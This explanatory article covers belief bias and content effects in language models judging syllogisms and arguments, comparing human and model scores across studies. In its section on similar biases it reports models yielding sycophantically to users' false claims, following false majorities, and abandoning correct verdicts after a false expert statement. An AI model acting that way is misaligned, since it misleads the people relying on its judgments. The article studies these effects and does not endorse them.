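# Content effects and belief bias in language models that reason and judge

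## What are content effects and belief bias?

A content effect is a change in how accurately someone reasons that comes from what a problem is about, while its logical form stays the same. Belief bias is the content effect in which people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists have reported it since the 1920s. Since 2022 computer scientists have reported it in language models too, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, introduce the effect with a pair of arguments much like these:

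> All students read. Some people who read write essays. So some students write essays.

> All students read. Some people who read are professors. So some students are professors.

Many people accept the argument about essays, but far fewer accept the one about professors. Both have the form "all A are B; some B are C; so some A are C", and neither conclusion follows. For example, the readers who write essays might all be retired journalists, and none of them students.

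### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, most logicians hold that validity depends only on an argument's logical form, not on whether its statements are true. The form is what remains when letters replace the words for particular things, leaving only words such as "all", "some" and "not". For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid even though every statement in it is false. An argument can also be invalid when all its statements are true. All popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lived there and was a pope, but the first two facts don't prove the third, because someone who isn't a pope could live there too.

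A valid argument whose premises are also true is called sound. The difference between validity and soundness partly explains why belief bias is tempting, because a false conclusion does show that an argument is unsound. Someone who rejects the toaster argument because toasters do not travel in time is right that it is unsound, but the question was whether it is valid.

Plausibility is how well a statement fits what people know or believe about the world. It comes in degrees, but experimenters usually treat it as binary. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, count a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world and implausible if it is false.

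### The four-cell design

An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be plausible or implausible, which gives four kinds of problem. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave people syllogisms of all four kinds. A syllogism draws a conclusion about two classes from two premises, each linking one of those classes to a third. Here is one of their sets, with "inexpensive" changed to "cheap".

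| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

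The table uses two pairs of premises and two conclusions, and its cells differ only in which conclusion is paired with which premises. The invalid argument with the plausible conclusion is easy to mistake for a valid one, because its premises leave open whether anything besides cigarettes is addictive and the reader fills that in from experience.

Critics of earlier experiments had argued that people were misreading the premises, taking "all A are B" to also mean "all B are A", rather than ignoring logic. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some C are B", which mean the same when reversed. Every conclusion had the form "some are not", so a preference for conclusions that sound like the premises could not favour one condition over another. A separate group of 32 people rated the conclusions for believability on a seven-point scale. They rated the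 "true" ones close to the top and the "false" ones, on average, only about a point below the middle. The experimenters then embedded most of the syllogisms in short passages written like newspaper articles and told participants to treat everything in the passage as true.

Problems are congruent when logic and belief point to the same answer (valid and plausible, or invalid and implausible) and incongruent when they point to opposite answers. A person who ignores the premises and judges only whether the conclusion is believable will get every congruent problem right, so only incongruent problems reveal the shortcut. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, an analysis of how autistic people reason, gives two examples with the same invalid form. "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is incongruent because the argument is invalid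 but its conclusion is true. "All insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects" is congruent because the conclusion is false, and its invalidity is much easier to see.

Content effects also occur outside judgements of this sort. In the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s that Lampinen and colleagues also gave to language models, a person sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and has to choose which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct cards are D and 7, but people pick the 3 much more often than the 7. When the rule is "anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older" and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16. Familiar content helps even though the logic is the same. This is not belief bias, because nobody is assessing a conclusion.

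### Language models as reasoners and as judges

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions in current systems. The model learns that cigarettes are addictive, for example, because the training text repeats this so often, without anyone entering it directly. Knowledge learned this way is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information the user supplies in the prompt. A syllogism test creates a conflict between the two by telling the model to reason only from the premises in the prompt when its parametric knowledge indicates that the conclusion is false.

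Experimenters can ask the model for a verdict immediately, without giving it worked examples, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call zero-shot prompting. They can also ask the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought by default.

A model judge is a language model used to grade, rank or accept answers, arguments, papers or hypotheses. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the common formats: a numerical score, a choice between two answers, a ranking, a pick from several options, and a written critique. The syllogism test is a simple version of the same task, since the model reads and judges an argument that someone else wrote. Developers usually check a model judge by how closely it agrees with human annotators or with a more advanced model. This is a weak check for belief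 bias because, if the annotators also prefer believable conclusions, a judge with the same preference will agree with them fairly well.

### Putting a number on the effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues condense the four cells into one content-effect score, CE. Write A for the share of correct verdicts in a cell. Then

CE = ½ × [ (A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)) ]

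Each bracketed difference is the accuracy gained when plausibility agrees with validity. Their test material comes from a set of 1,280 syllogisms, which covers 64 types with ten trios of terms such as labradors, dogs and canines, each in a plausible and an implausible version. (Some of the valid ones follow traditional logic in assuming that every class has members. "All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines" fails if there are no labradors.) Qwen2.5-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, scored as follows with zero-shot prompting:

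- valid and plausible, 100.00 percent correct; valid and implausible, 60.92 percent; difference 39.08 points
- invalid and implausible, 98.04 percent correct; invalid and plausible, 67.50 percent; difference 30.54 points

Half the sum of the differences is 34.81 points, so CE = 0.348.

A judge that called every argument with a plausible conclusion valid and every other argument invalid would score 1. A negative score would mean a bias against plausible conclusions. Zero means that plausibility has no net influence. A perfect logician scores 0, but so does a judge that guesses at random or always answers "valid", so interpreting the score also requires overall accuracy, which was 81.62 percent for Qwen2.5-32B.

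The same figures also show how often the model answered "valid", since that is the wrong answer for an invalid argument. When the conclusions were plausible, it answered "valid" for 100 percent of the valid arguments and 32.5 percent of the invalid ones. When they were implausible, the rates were about 61 and 2 percent. The model therefore separated valid from invalid arguments in both groups. Plausibility changed its response criterion, which is how readily it answers "valid", more than its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. CE is the average size of that shift, so a model can have a high CE and still have a fair grasp of logic.

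Scores from different studies are not always comparable, even when they share a name. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition for systems that judge syllogisms in up to twelve languages, defines "content effect" as the average of two accuracy gaps. One is the gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the same validity, as in CE. The other is the gap between valid and invalid arguments with the same plausibility, which reflects any general tendency to answer "valid". A judge that answers "valid" to everything therefore scores 0 on CE but half the maximum on the competition's measure. The organisers penalise content effects by dividing accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect) to get a combined score, according to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants. Psychologists often score individuals by counting biased responses. *The Measurement of Individual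 Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses four pairs of items and counts a response as biased if the person gets the incongruent item wrong and its congruent partner right.

### Similar biases

Several other biases resemble belief bias, and researchers use the labels inconsistently. It helps to distinguish the biases by what an experimenter would have to remove to make each effect disappear.

In the bandwagon effect, a model follows a majority opinion stated in the prompt. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by inserting a sentence that falsely said most people favoured the wrong answer. On one set of paired answers, where the judge had to pick the one that human readers preferred, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73 to 37 percent. On questions of fact, accuracy averaged over five models fell by at most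 four points in any subject. A model judge might also favour the prevailing view, the position that most sources or specialists hold at the time, even when the prompt mentions no majority. That tendency would come from parametric knowledge, which the model acquires in training, and it is closer to belief bias than to the bandwagon effect.

Sycophancy means going along with the user's stated or implied beliefs, even false ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measure it by replaying a conversation with and without the user's line of disagreement. The model's own leanings are present in both replays, so any difference comes from the user's disagreement. But a model that gives way may have been unsure from the start, as Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They asked a model each question 50 or 100 times before any pushback, and counted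 a later change of answer as pure sycophancy only if the answer had never varied. On economics questions, seven models switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user in an average of 10.1 percent of cases where their earlier answers had all been the same, and 37.6 percent of cases where they had varied. Belief bias, by contrast, doesn't depend on the user having an opinion. When a user asserts something that the training text contradicts, the two biases push the model toward opposite answers.

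Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for one's own view, or to interpret evidence in its favour. It affects how a reasoner investigates, whereas belief bias affects how a reasoner judges a finished argument. In Peter Wason's classic 1960 test, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, propose further triples, hear whether each one fits, and try to name the rule, which is "increasing numbers". People who suspect "even numbers going up by two" tend to try 8, 10, 12, although trying 1, 2, 3 would show them that their guess is wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of the game on eleven language models. With the plain instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. Switching on long reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33 to 41 percent but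 lowered its ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting tests from 0.50 to 0.14. Written-out reasoning reduces the content effect on syllogisms, so the two biases evidently do not rise and fall together. The ratio is an imperfect measure, since a triple that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower, but Jhaveri and colleagues use it because most of their rules are broad.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges tools to inspect another AI system's work, along with one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already found the work incomplete, or complete. The sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' correct verdicts. They call this confirmation bias, but deference to authority would be a plainer name, because the belief that prevailed was the one attributed to the expert. In two of the four judges, most of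 the reversals came after the judge had reached the right conclusion itself.

Belief bias comes from beliefs stored in the model's parameters, so an experimenter cannot test for it by deleting a sentence from the prompt. The experimenter can only change the subject of the argument and keep its form.

### From syllogisms to hypotheses

That method works because a syllogism is valid or invalid regardless of what anyone believes. Evans and colleagues also looked beyond syllogisms when they discussed their results. They suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They compared this with a 1979 finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross that readers of research studies took results they agreed with at face value and found fault with the methods behind results they didn't like.

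Paradigm-conforming bias means rating a scientific hypothesis higher because it fits accepted theory, beyond what its evidence and prior probability justify. Prior probability is the hypothesis's chance of being right before the new evidence came in. The logical form of a hypothesis does not settle whether it is true or worth testing, and its fit with established knowledge is a legitimate reason to rate it higher. Suppose two proposals explain the same trial result, one by a mechanism biologists know well and the other by a mechanism nobody has observed. An evaluator who prefers the familiar mechanism may be responding to a real difference in prior probability, but may also be favoring it more than that difference justifies.

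The text alone doesn't show how much of an AI evaluator's lean towards accepted ideas is justified, whereas an argument's form shows whether it is valid. Researchers therefore need a substitute for an answer key. They can hold the evidence fixed and vary how well the hypothesis fits accepted theory, wait to see which hypotheses succeed, or compare the evaluator's ratings with those of human experts. The expert comparison can show whether the evaluator leans further towards accepted ideas than the experts do, but it won't detect any lean they share.

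## How strong is the effect in people and in language models?

### The effect in people

The cigarette syllogisms come from three experiments that Evans and colleagues ran with 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Each student judged arguments of all four kinds, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the conclusion followed. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers and the content-effect score (CE) calculated from them.

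| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 | 0.39 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 | 0.50 |
| All three, weighted by people | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 | 0.47 |

Later accounts often quote the averages in the bottom row, which do not appear in the 1983 paper. By those averages, a plausible conclusion raised acceptance by 32 points when the argument was valid and by 61 points when it was invalid. Validity raised acceptance by about 32 points on average, so belief had a larger effect than logic. The students got 89 percent of the problems right when belief and logic agreed, but only 42 percent when they conflicted, which is worse than guessing.

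The journal version of *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that people accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90 percent of the time. That figure fits Experiment 1, which had 24 students and was the smallest of the three experiments. In the other two, the rate was about two thirds.

Experiment 2 tested whether the newspaper-style passages had caused the effect by obscuring the premises. One group of 16 students saw only the premises and the conclusion. CE for that group works out to 0.28, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the three groups that read passages, but with so few people the differences were not significant. The group without passages is the closest human counterpart to most tests of language models, which rarely present a syllogism within a story. In Experiment 3, the instructions stressed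 that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end. CE was still 0.50, so misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the effect.

The effect was about twice as large for invalid arguments. Evans and colleagues preferred two explanations, which their data could not separate. First, the premises of an invalid argument usually leave its conclusion possible, so a student who accepts it contradicts nothing in the passage. Second, the "false" conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, so students may have had a weaker reason to reject the valid arguments than to accept the invalid ones. The students' spoken explanations are evidence against the idea, mentioned earlier, that people check the logic only when they disagree with the conclusion. If that were right, far fewer students should have talked about the conclusion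 alone when they found it unbelievable, but the share fell only from 43 to 38 percent.

Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person, so people do not divide neatly into logical and biased reasoners. In their Experiment 3, each student judged two valid arguments with implausible conclusions, one in each of two layouts. Of the 16 students who accepted the first argument, 9 accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

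Later experiments with other material found effects at least as clear. In 2019, *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* reported that 94 percent of 50 untrained people correctly accepted "all animals are mortal, all humans are animals, so all humans are mortal", but only 4 percent correctly rejected "all flowers fade, all roses fade, so all roses are flowers". In a trained group of 80, still only 10 percent rejected the argument about roses. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, which used a short test with a mix of items, found 99 percent correct answers when belief agreed with logic and 55 percent when they conflicted. It compares these with the 97 and 43 percent that Evans and colleagues gave in their 1983 text for Experiment 3. The 97 is probably a slip, since the acceptance rates in their table average about 92.

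### Three tasks, from easy to hard

Lampinen and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the effect in language models, in a 2022 preprint that was published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They wrote new problems, because existing ones might have been in the models' training text, and gave the same problems to people. They tested Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded, on three tasks of quite different difficulty.

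The easiest task was a one-step inference. A typical item begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" and offers two endings, "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second is correct, although it contradicts common knowledge. People and models both did well, and content did not significantly affect the accuracy of either.

Content did affect the models' confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the gap between its top two probabilities measures how confident it is in its choice. On these easy items, the gap was smaller when the correct ending contradicted common knowledge. An effect can therefore appear in a model's probabilities even when its accuracy is too high to show it.

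The effect was strong on syllogisms. People and all five models answered more accurately when belief and logic agreed. People, GPT-3.5 and the two larger PaLM 2 models also showed the asymmetry found in 1983. They tended to accept plausible conclusions whatever the logic, and logic affected their answers more when the conclusion was implausible. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 did not show this difference, and their answers depended more on content than on validity throughout. When nonsense words replaced the real ones, people and models had a slight bias towards answering "valid".

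The third task was the Wason selection task, with the cards D, F, 3 and 7 and the rule that a D must have a 3 on the back. Only a D paired with another number would break the rule, so the right cards to turn over are D, which might have another number behind it, and 7, which might have a D. Nothing behind the 3 or the F can break the rule, because it allows other letters to go with a 3 and any number to go with an F. People who choose D and 3 are picking the two cards that the rule mentions, a habit psychologists call matching bias. Earlier research had found that even mathematics students and academic mathematicians get the abstract version right less than half the time.

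Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, their human participants did not do significantly better than chance, and a second group who could earn a bonus did no better than the first. Only the slowest 15 percent, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules like the one about drinking age. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better with realistic rules, though that improvement was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

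People and models also tended to fail on the same individual problems. Lampinen and colleagues compared accuracy item by item and found a significant relationship for both the one-step inferences and the syllogisms, after controlling for the kind of problem. The relationship is modest, with test statistics that correspond to correlations of roughly 0.12 for the inferences and 0.26 for the syllogisms. On both tasks, the models were also less confident about the problems that took people longer. People and models therefore share more than a similar average gap, but most of the variation in how hard syllogisms are for people does not predict which ones a model will get wrong.

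Giving the models a few worked examples raised their accuracy a little, but the content effects remained. Larger size and further training to follow instructions did not reliably weaken the effects either. The models did not write out their reasoning in these tests. Doing so made a much larger difference in later tests.

### Immediate answers and written-out reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the set of syllogisms described earlier. The models gave an immediate verdict in one condition and reasoned step by step in the other. Chain of thought reduced CE from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B, the model in the earlier worked example, and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. The table below gives the full results, some of which differ from these figures in the third decimal place. Its middle columns show, in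 points, the two gains that are averaged to give the immediate-answer score.

| | CE, immediate answer | Gain on valid arguments | Gain on invalid arguments | CE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 71 | 12 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 60 | 12 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 39 | 31 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 29 | 10 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 29 | 15 | 0.014 |
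| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 36 | 6 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 6 | 6 | 0.064 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 28 | 15 | 0.104 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | 16 | 10 | −0.006 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 24 | 12 | 0.021 |
| People, 1983, all experiments | 0.47 | 32 | 61 | |

Every model scores below the pooled human score of 0.47, even when answering immediately. But the 16 students who saw bare premises scored 0.28, in the middle of the models' range. This evidence is too weak to conclude that models are less prone to the effect than people, because the models and people were given different syllogisms and the human group was very small.

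The middle columns show a clearer difference. In people, plausibility mattered more for invalid arguments, which they accepted because they found the conclusion plausible. In nine of the ten models, it mattered more for valid arguments, which the models rejected because the conclusion was implausible. In the tenth, Qwen3-32B, it mattered equally for both. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 29 percent of those with an implausible one.

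Part of the reversal may come from the choice of problems. Evans and colleagues used an invalid form that looks almost exactly like the valid one, with two terms exchanged. The model test used invalid arguments of every type, and many are obviously wrong whatever their content. Even so, the reversal qualifies the claim that models err in the same way as people. Lampinen and colleagues found the human pattern in three of their five models, but these newer models do not show it.

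Chain of thought lowered CE in nine of the ten models and raised accuracy in all of them. The exception on CE was again Qwen3-32B, whose CE was already low and stayed at about 0.06. In Gemma3-12B the effect vanished, although the model still answered about one in twenty syllogisms incorrectly. In nearly all of these errors it accepted an invalid argument, equally often with plausible and implausible conclusions. CE is designed not to measure this general tendency to answer "valid". The test contained only 384 syllogisms, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

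Models also don't always reason when told to. Qwen2.5-7B mostly gave a direct answer with two of the three wordings of the step-by-step prompt, and its average CE across all three was 0.226, well above the 0.147 in the table. Qwen3-4B also mostly answered directly with one wording. Bertolazzi and colleagues left those runs out when they analysed what predicts the size of the effect.

Thinking aloud did not help people in this way. In Experiment 2 of the 1983 study, students who spoke their thoughts while solving the problems showed as much belief bias as students who worked in silence. In about a quarter of the spoken reports, students reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. These students sided with belief on 54 percent of the invalid, plausible problems and 30 percent of the valid, implausible ones, compared with 73 and 70 percent, respectively, for students who talked only about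 the conclusion. The comparison doesn't prove that starting from the premises reduced the bias, because the students chose their own approach. But it suggests that written-out reasoning may help a model mainly when it begins with the premises, before the model has settled on an answer.

### Scores of more recent models

Many models from 2025 make almost no errors on short syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, using four kinds of prompt. Six models scored above 95 percent. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher on congruent problems than on incongruent ones. The gap was about 1 point for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking, and 47 points for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B.

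The large gaps are less informative than they look, because the four kinds of problem are very unequal in number. The published totals imply 18 valid and plausible arguments, 58 valid and implausible, 20 invalid and plausible, and 64 invalid and implausible. Half of the 160 use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as implausible. Most of the congruent problems are therefore invalid and most of the incongruent ones are valid. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would get 78 percent of the congruent problems right and 26 percent of the incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points, even though content had no effect on its answers.

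Llama 3.2 3B rejected most arguments, accepting only 16 percent of the valid ones and almost none of the invalid ones. If those rates were the same for every subject, they would produce a gap of about 43 points, close to the measured gap of 47. Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking accepted 43 percent of the valid arguments, which would produce a gap of about 30 points, compared with a measured gap of 28. Nearly all of the apparent belief bias in these two models therefore comes from a tendency to reject arguments whatever their subject.

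The correction can also work in the other direction. Google's Gemma 3 27B accepted most arguments of every kind, which alone would produce a gap of about −25 points. Its actual gap was −13.7, so plausibility seems to have added about 11 points to the gap, even though the uncorrected figure looks like a bias against plausible conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's gap shrinks only from 12.5 points to about 10. After the correction, many models still show some belief bias, but their ranking changes.

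Step-by-step prompting made no significant difference in this test, which seems to conflict with the results of Bertolazzi and colleagues. The prompts probably explain the discrepancy. Poddar and colleagues told the models to think step by step and then respond with exactly one word, "correct" or "incorrect", so a model without a separate thinking phase had nowhere to write its reasoning.

Model scores vary most on *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese test of 5,000 valid syllogisms whose conclusions contradict common knowledge. Models had to judge whether each conclusion followed. GPT-5-mini answered 99.7 percent correctly, GPT-4o 79.5 percent, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, 7.2 percent.

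Every argument in this set is valid, so a model would score 100 percent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". The set has no plausible arguments for comparison, so CE can't be calculated, and it has no invalid ones, so good logic can't be distinguished from a low response criterion. Claude 3 Opus scored 61.1 percent on an older collection of about 300 syllogisms that also conflict with belief, so its 7.2 percent here cannot be a stable measure of its ability. Some low scores come from responses that never settle on an answer. An early Japanese model that scored 11 percent often discussed the oddity of the premises until it reached its length limit.

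The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues took 100 syllogisms that GPT-4o had got wrong and tried them again with different prompts. Repeating the original prompt produced 5 correct answers. A prompt that told the model to analyse the premises, then their relationship, and only then the conclusion produced 87. A warning that the problem might conflict with belief produced 76. Asking politely produced 65, which is hard to explain as better logic. Many of GPT-4o's errors must have been close calls that a small change in wording could reverse.

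The amount of reasoning had a similar influence on GPT-5-nano, which lets developers set how much it reasons before answering. On the same syllogisms with the same prompt, it scored 98.8 percent at the medium setting and 69.2 percent at the minimum setting. Qwen3-32B, however, scored above 99 percent with its thinking phase on or off, so a model can do well on this test without reasoning at length.

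Belief also affects reasoning about obligation and permission, called deontic reasoning. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge one-step inferences such as "it is not permitted to do this, so it is not obligatory to do it". They filled the same patterns with statements that fit common sense, statements that contradict it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children"), and nonsense. GPT-4o was right on 94.0 percent of the common-sense problems, 87.3 percent of the nonsense ones and 72.3 percent of those that contradicted common sense. Compared with nonsense, implausible content lowered its accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, while plausible content raised it by only 6.7. These figures are not directly comparable with CE, because Ozeki and colleagues sort problems by whether the statements are plausible, not by whether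 plausibility and validity agree.

Microsoft's Phi-4 is listed as scoring 75.9 percent on common-sense problems and 88.0 percent on problems that contradict common sense, but these two figures were almost certainly swapped. The other models' percentages imply that there were 200 problems of the first kind and 220 of the second, and no whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0 percent. Swapping the figures back also gives exactly the 82.5 percent that Ozeki and colleagues report as Phi-4's overall score. If the figures were swapped, all five models did better on these inferences when the content was plausible.

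The gaps were smaller and less consistent on two-premise arguments about obligations. GPT-4o scored 83.1 percent with common-sense content and 78.8 percent with content that contradicted common sense, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did better when the content contradicted common sense.

Chain of thought did little to improve accuracy on the one-step deontic inferences. It raised GPT-4o from 84.2 to 85.3 percent and lowered Phi-4 from 82.5 to 78.6. Sometimes the reasoning led to a defensible answer that was marked wrong. From "you must take care of your health", GPT-4o did not infer "you can choose to take care of your health", because it reasoned that a duty leaves no choice. Ozeki and colleagues had used "can choose to" to express permission. The benefit that Bertolazzi and colleagues found on syllogisms may therefore depend on wording that leaves little room for interpretation.

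The newest models in all these tests date from 2025. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) covers later models, but it measures confirmation bias in AI agents that search for information. It found no detectable effect in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, an effect of about 21 points in the Chinese model GLM-5, and effects of more than 40 points in two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Confirmation bias and belief bias can change in different directions, so these results do not show how the same models would judge a syllogism. But they do make it unsafe to assume that all related biases faded as models improved.

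### What a near-perfect score on syllogisms means

If a model judges nearly every syllogism correctly on a test that includes all four kinds of problem, it can separate logical form from content under those conditions. This is a real change since 2022. But the conditions are favourable, and several of them are absent when a model judges ordinary arguments.

The form of a short syllogism is easy to recognise. Each of its three statements has one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some are not"), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 256 possible forms. Traditional logic counts 24 of them as valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) entered SemEval-2026 Task 11, the syllogism competition, with a system that translates each argument into its form and looks the form up in a list of those 24. It got a perfect score on the basic English task. Looking up a form doesn't depend on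 beliefs about the argument's content, so the lookup cannot have a belief bias. A model that has learned the same list from textbooks in its training data could do equally well.

The competition's organisers tried to make the form less obvious. One item has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal, all in padded wording such as "aquatic creatures known as fish". The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. Without the padding, the argument is still three short statements about three classes. In an argument from a newspaper or a scientific paper, the reader first has to work out the premises, including any the author left unstated, and how strongly they are supposed to support the conclusion. Belief can influence each of those steps before the reader judges validity.

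The choice of argument forms also matters within syllogisms. With its thinking phase off, Qwen3-32B scored 99.6 percent on the Japanese set, where all the arguments are valid and many have familiar patterns such as "all A are B, all C are A, so all C are B". The test by Bertolazzi and colleagues covers all the combinations of premises, and there the model accepted 89.7 percent of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions when it answered immediately. The two tests also differed in language and wording, so the forms may not account for the whole difference.

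The instructions help too. Poddar and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert in syllogistic reasoning and define "correct" to mean that the conclusion follows from the premises. Even the plainest Japanese prompt asks whether the conclusion follows logically. A good score under such instructions shows that a model can set its beliefs aside when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. GPT-4o's response to a warning about belief suggests that the difference can be large. People who ask a model to grade an essay or review a paper seldom add such a warning, and often would not want the model to ignore what it knows.

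Accuracy near 100 percent leaves little room for a content effect to show. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on about 0.4 percent of Poddar and colleagues' problems, so its accuracy on congruent and incongruent problems could hardly have differed by more than one point. People likewise showed no significant effect on the question about puddles and seas, but the same participants showed a strong one on syllogisms. Syllogisms may now be too easy to show an effect in current models, as the puddle question was for people and for the models of 2022. Detecting any remaining effect would require harder arguments or a measure of confidence, like the one that revealed an effect on the easy inferences when accuracy did not.

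## Why do models confuse plausibility with validity, and what stops it?

### Explanations of belief bias in people

Psychologists' explanations of belief bias suggest what to look for in a model. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe dual-process theory as the most influential. On this view, people think either quickly and intuitively (System 1) or slowly and deliberately (System 2). They can tell at once whether a conclusion sounds true, but checking whether it follows takes effort, and people who don't make the effort answer from belief. Brain studies give the theory some support by linking the two kinds of reasoning to different regions. But effort doesn't always help, since thinking aloud did not make the students in the 1983 study less biased.

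A more specific proposal, selective scrutiny, is that people examine the logic only when a conclusion seems wrong. This would explain why validity raised acceptance in the 1983 results by 46 percentage points for implausible conclusions but only 18 for plausible ones. However, the students' spoken reports gave the proposal little support.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) questioned whether that difference needs explaining. They asked people how confident they were in each verdict, which shows how the verdicts would change if the same people were stricter or more lenient. They concluded that a believable conclusion makes people readier to say "valid" without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones can hide this. When people accept almost everything, the rate for valid arguments has little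 room to rise, so the gap narrows even if people can tell the two apart as well as before.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If people fail to check, they need to reason more, but if belief only moves the response criterion, moving it back might be enough. Both kinds of remedy exist for language models.

### An explanation from the training text

People who write down an argument are usually trying to establish something true from premises they believe. Valid arguments in most text therefore also have true conclusions, and a model rarely needs to distinguish validity from truth to predict such text. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that this is the origin of the content effect in models. Testing the conjecture would require training models on text with different shares of valid arguments from false premises and comparing the results.

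The conjecture fits the errors of most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. A model that has rarely seen valid arguments with false premises should have most trouble with valid arguments whose conclusions are implausible. Seven of the ten models did worst on these arguments when they answered immediately. The other three did worst on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, as people did in 1983.

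Training on balanced examples can also remove the confusion, at least for short syllogisms. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, wrote a program that generates syllogisms in all 256 forms, using nouns from a dictionary database, nonsense words or symbols. They trained a small language model on 23,524 examples, divided equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility, so plausibility did not help predict validity. The model judged every English syllogism in the competition's test correctly, even without the extra penalties for bias that they had designed. This result does not show that unbalanced training text caused the confusion.

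### Directions for validity and plausibility

The confusion should leave traces inside a model, whatever causes it. A model processes text in layers, 64 of them in Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving the point in one direction makes the model process the text as if it were more true or more harmful.

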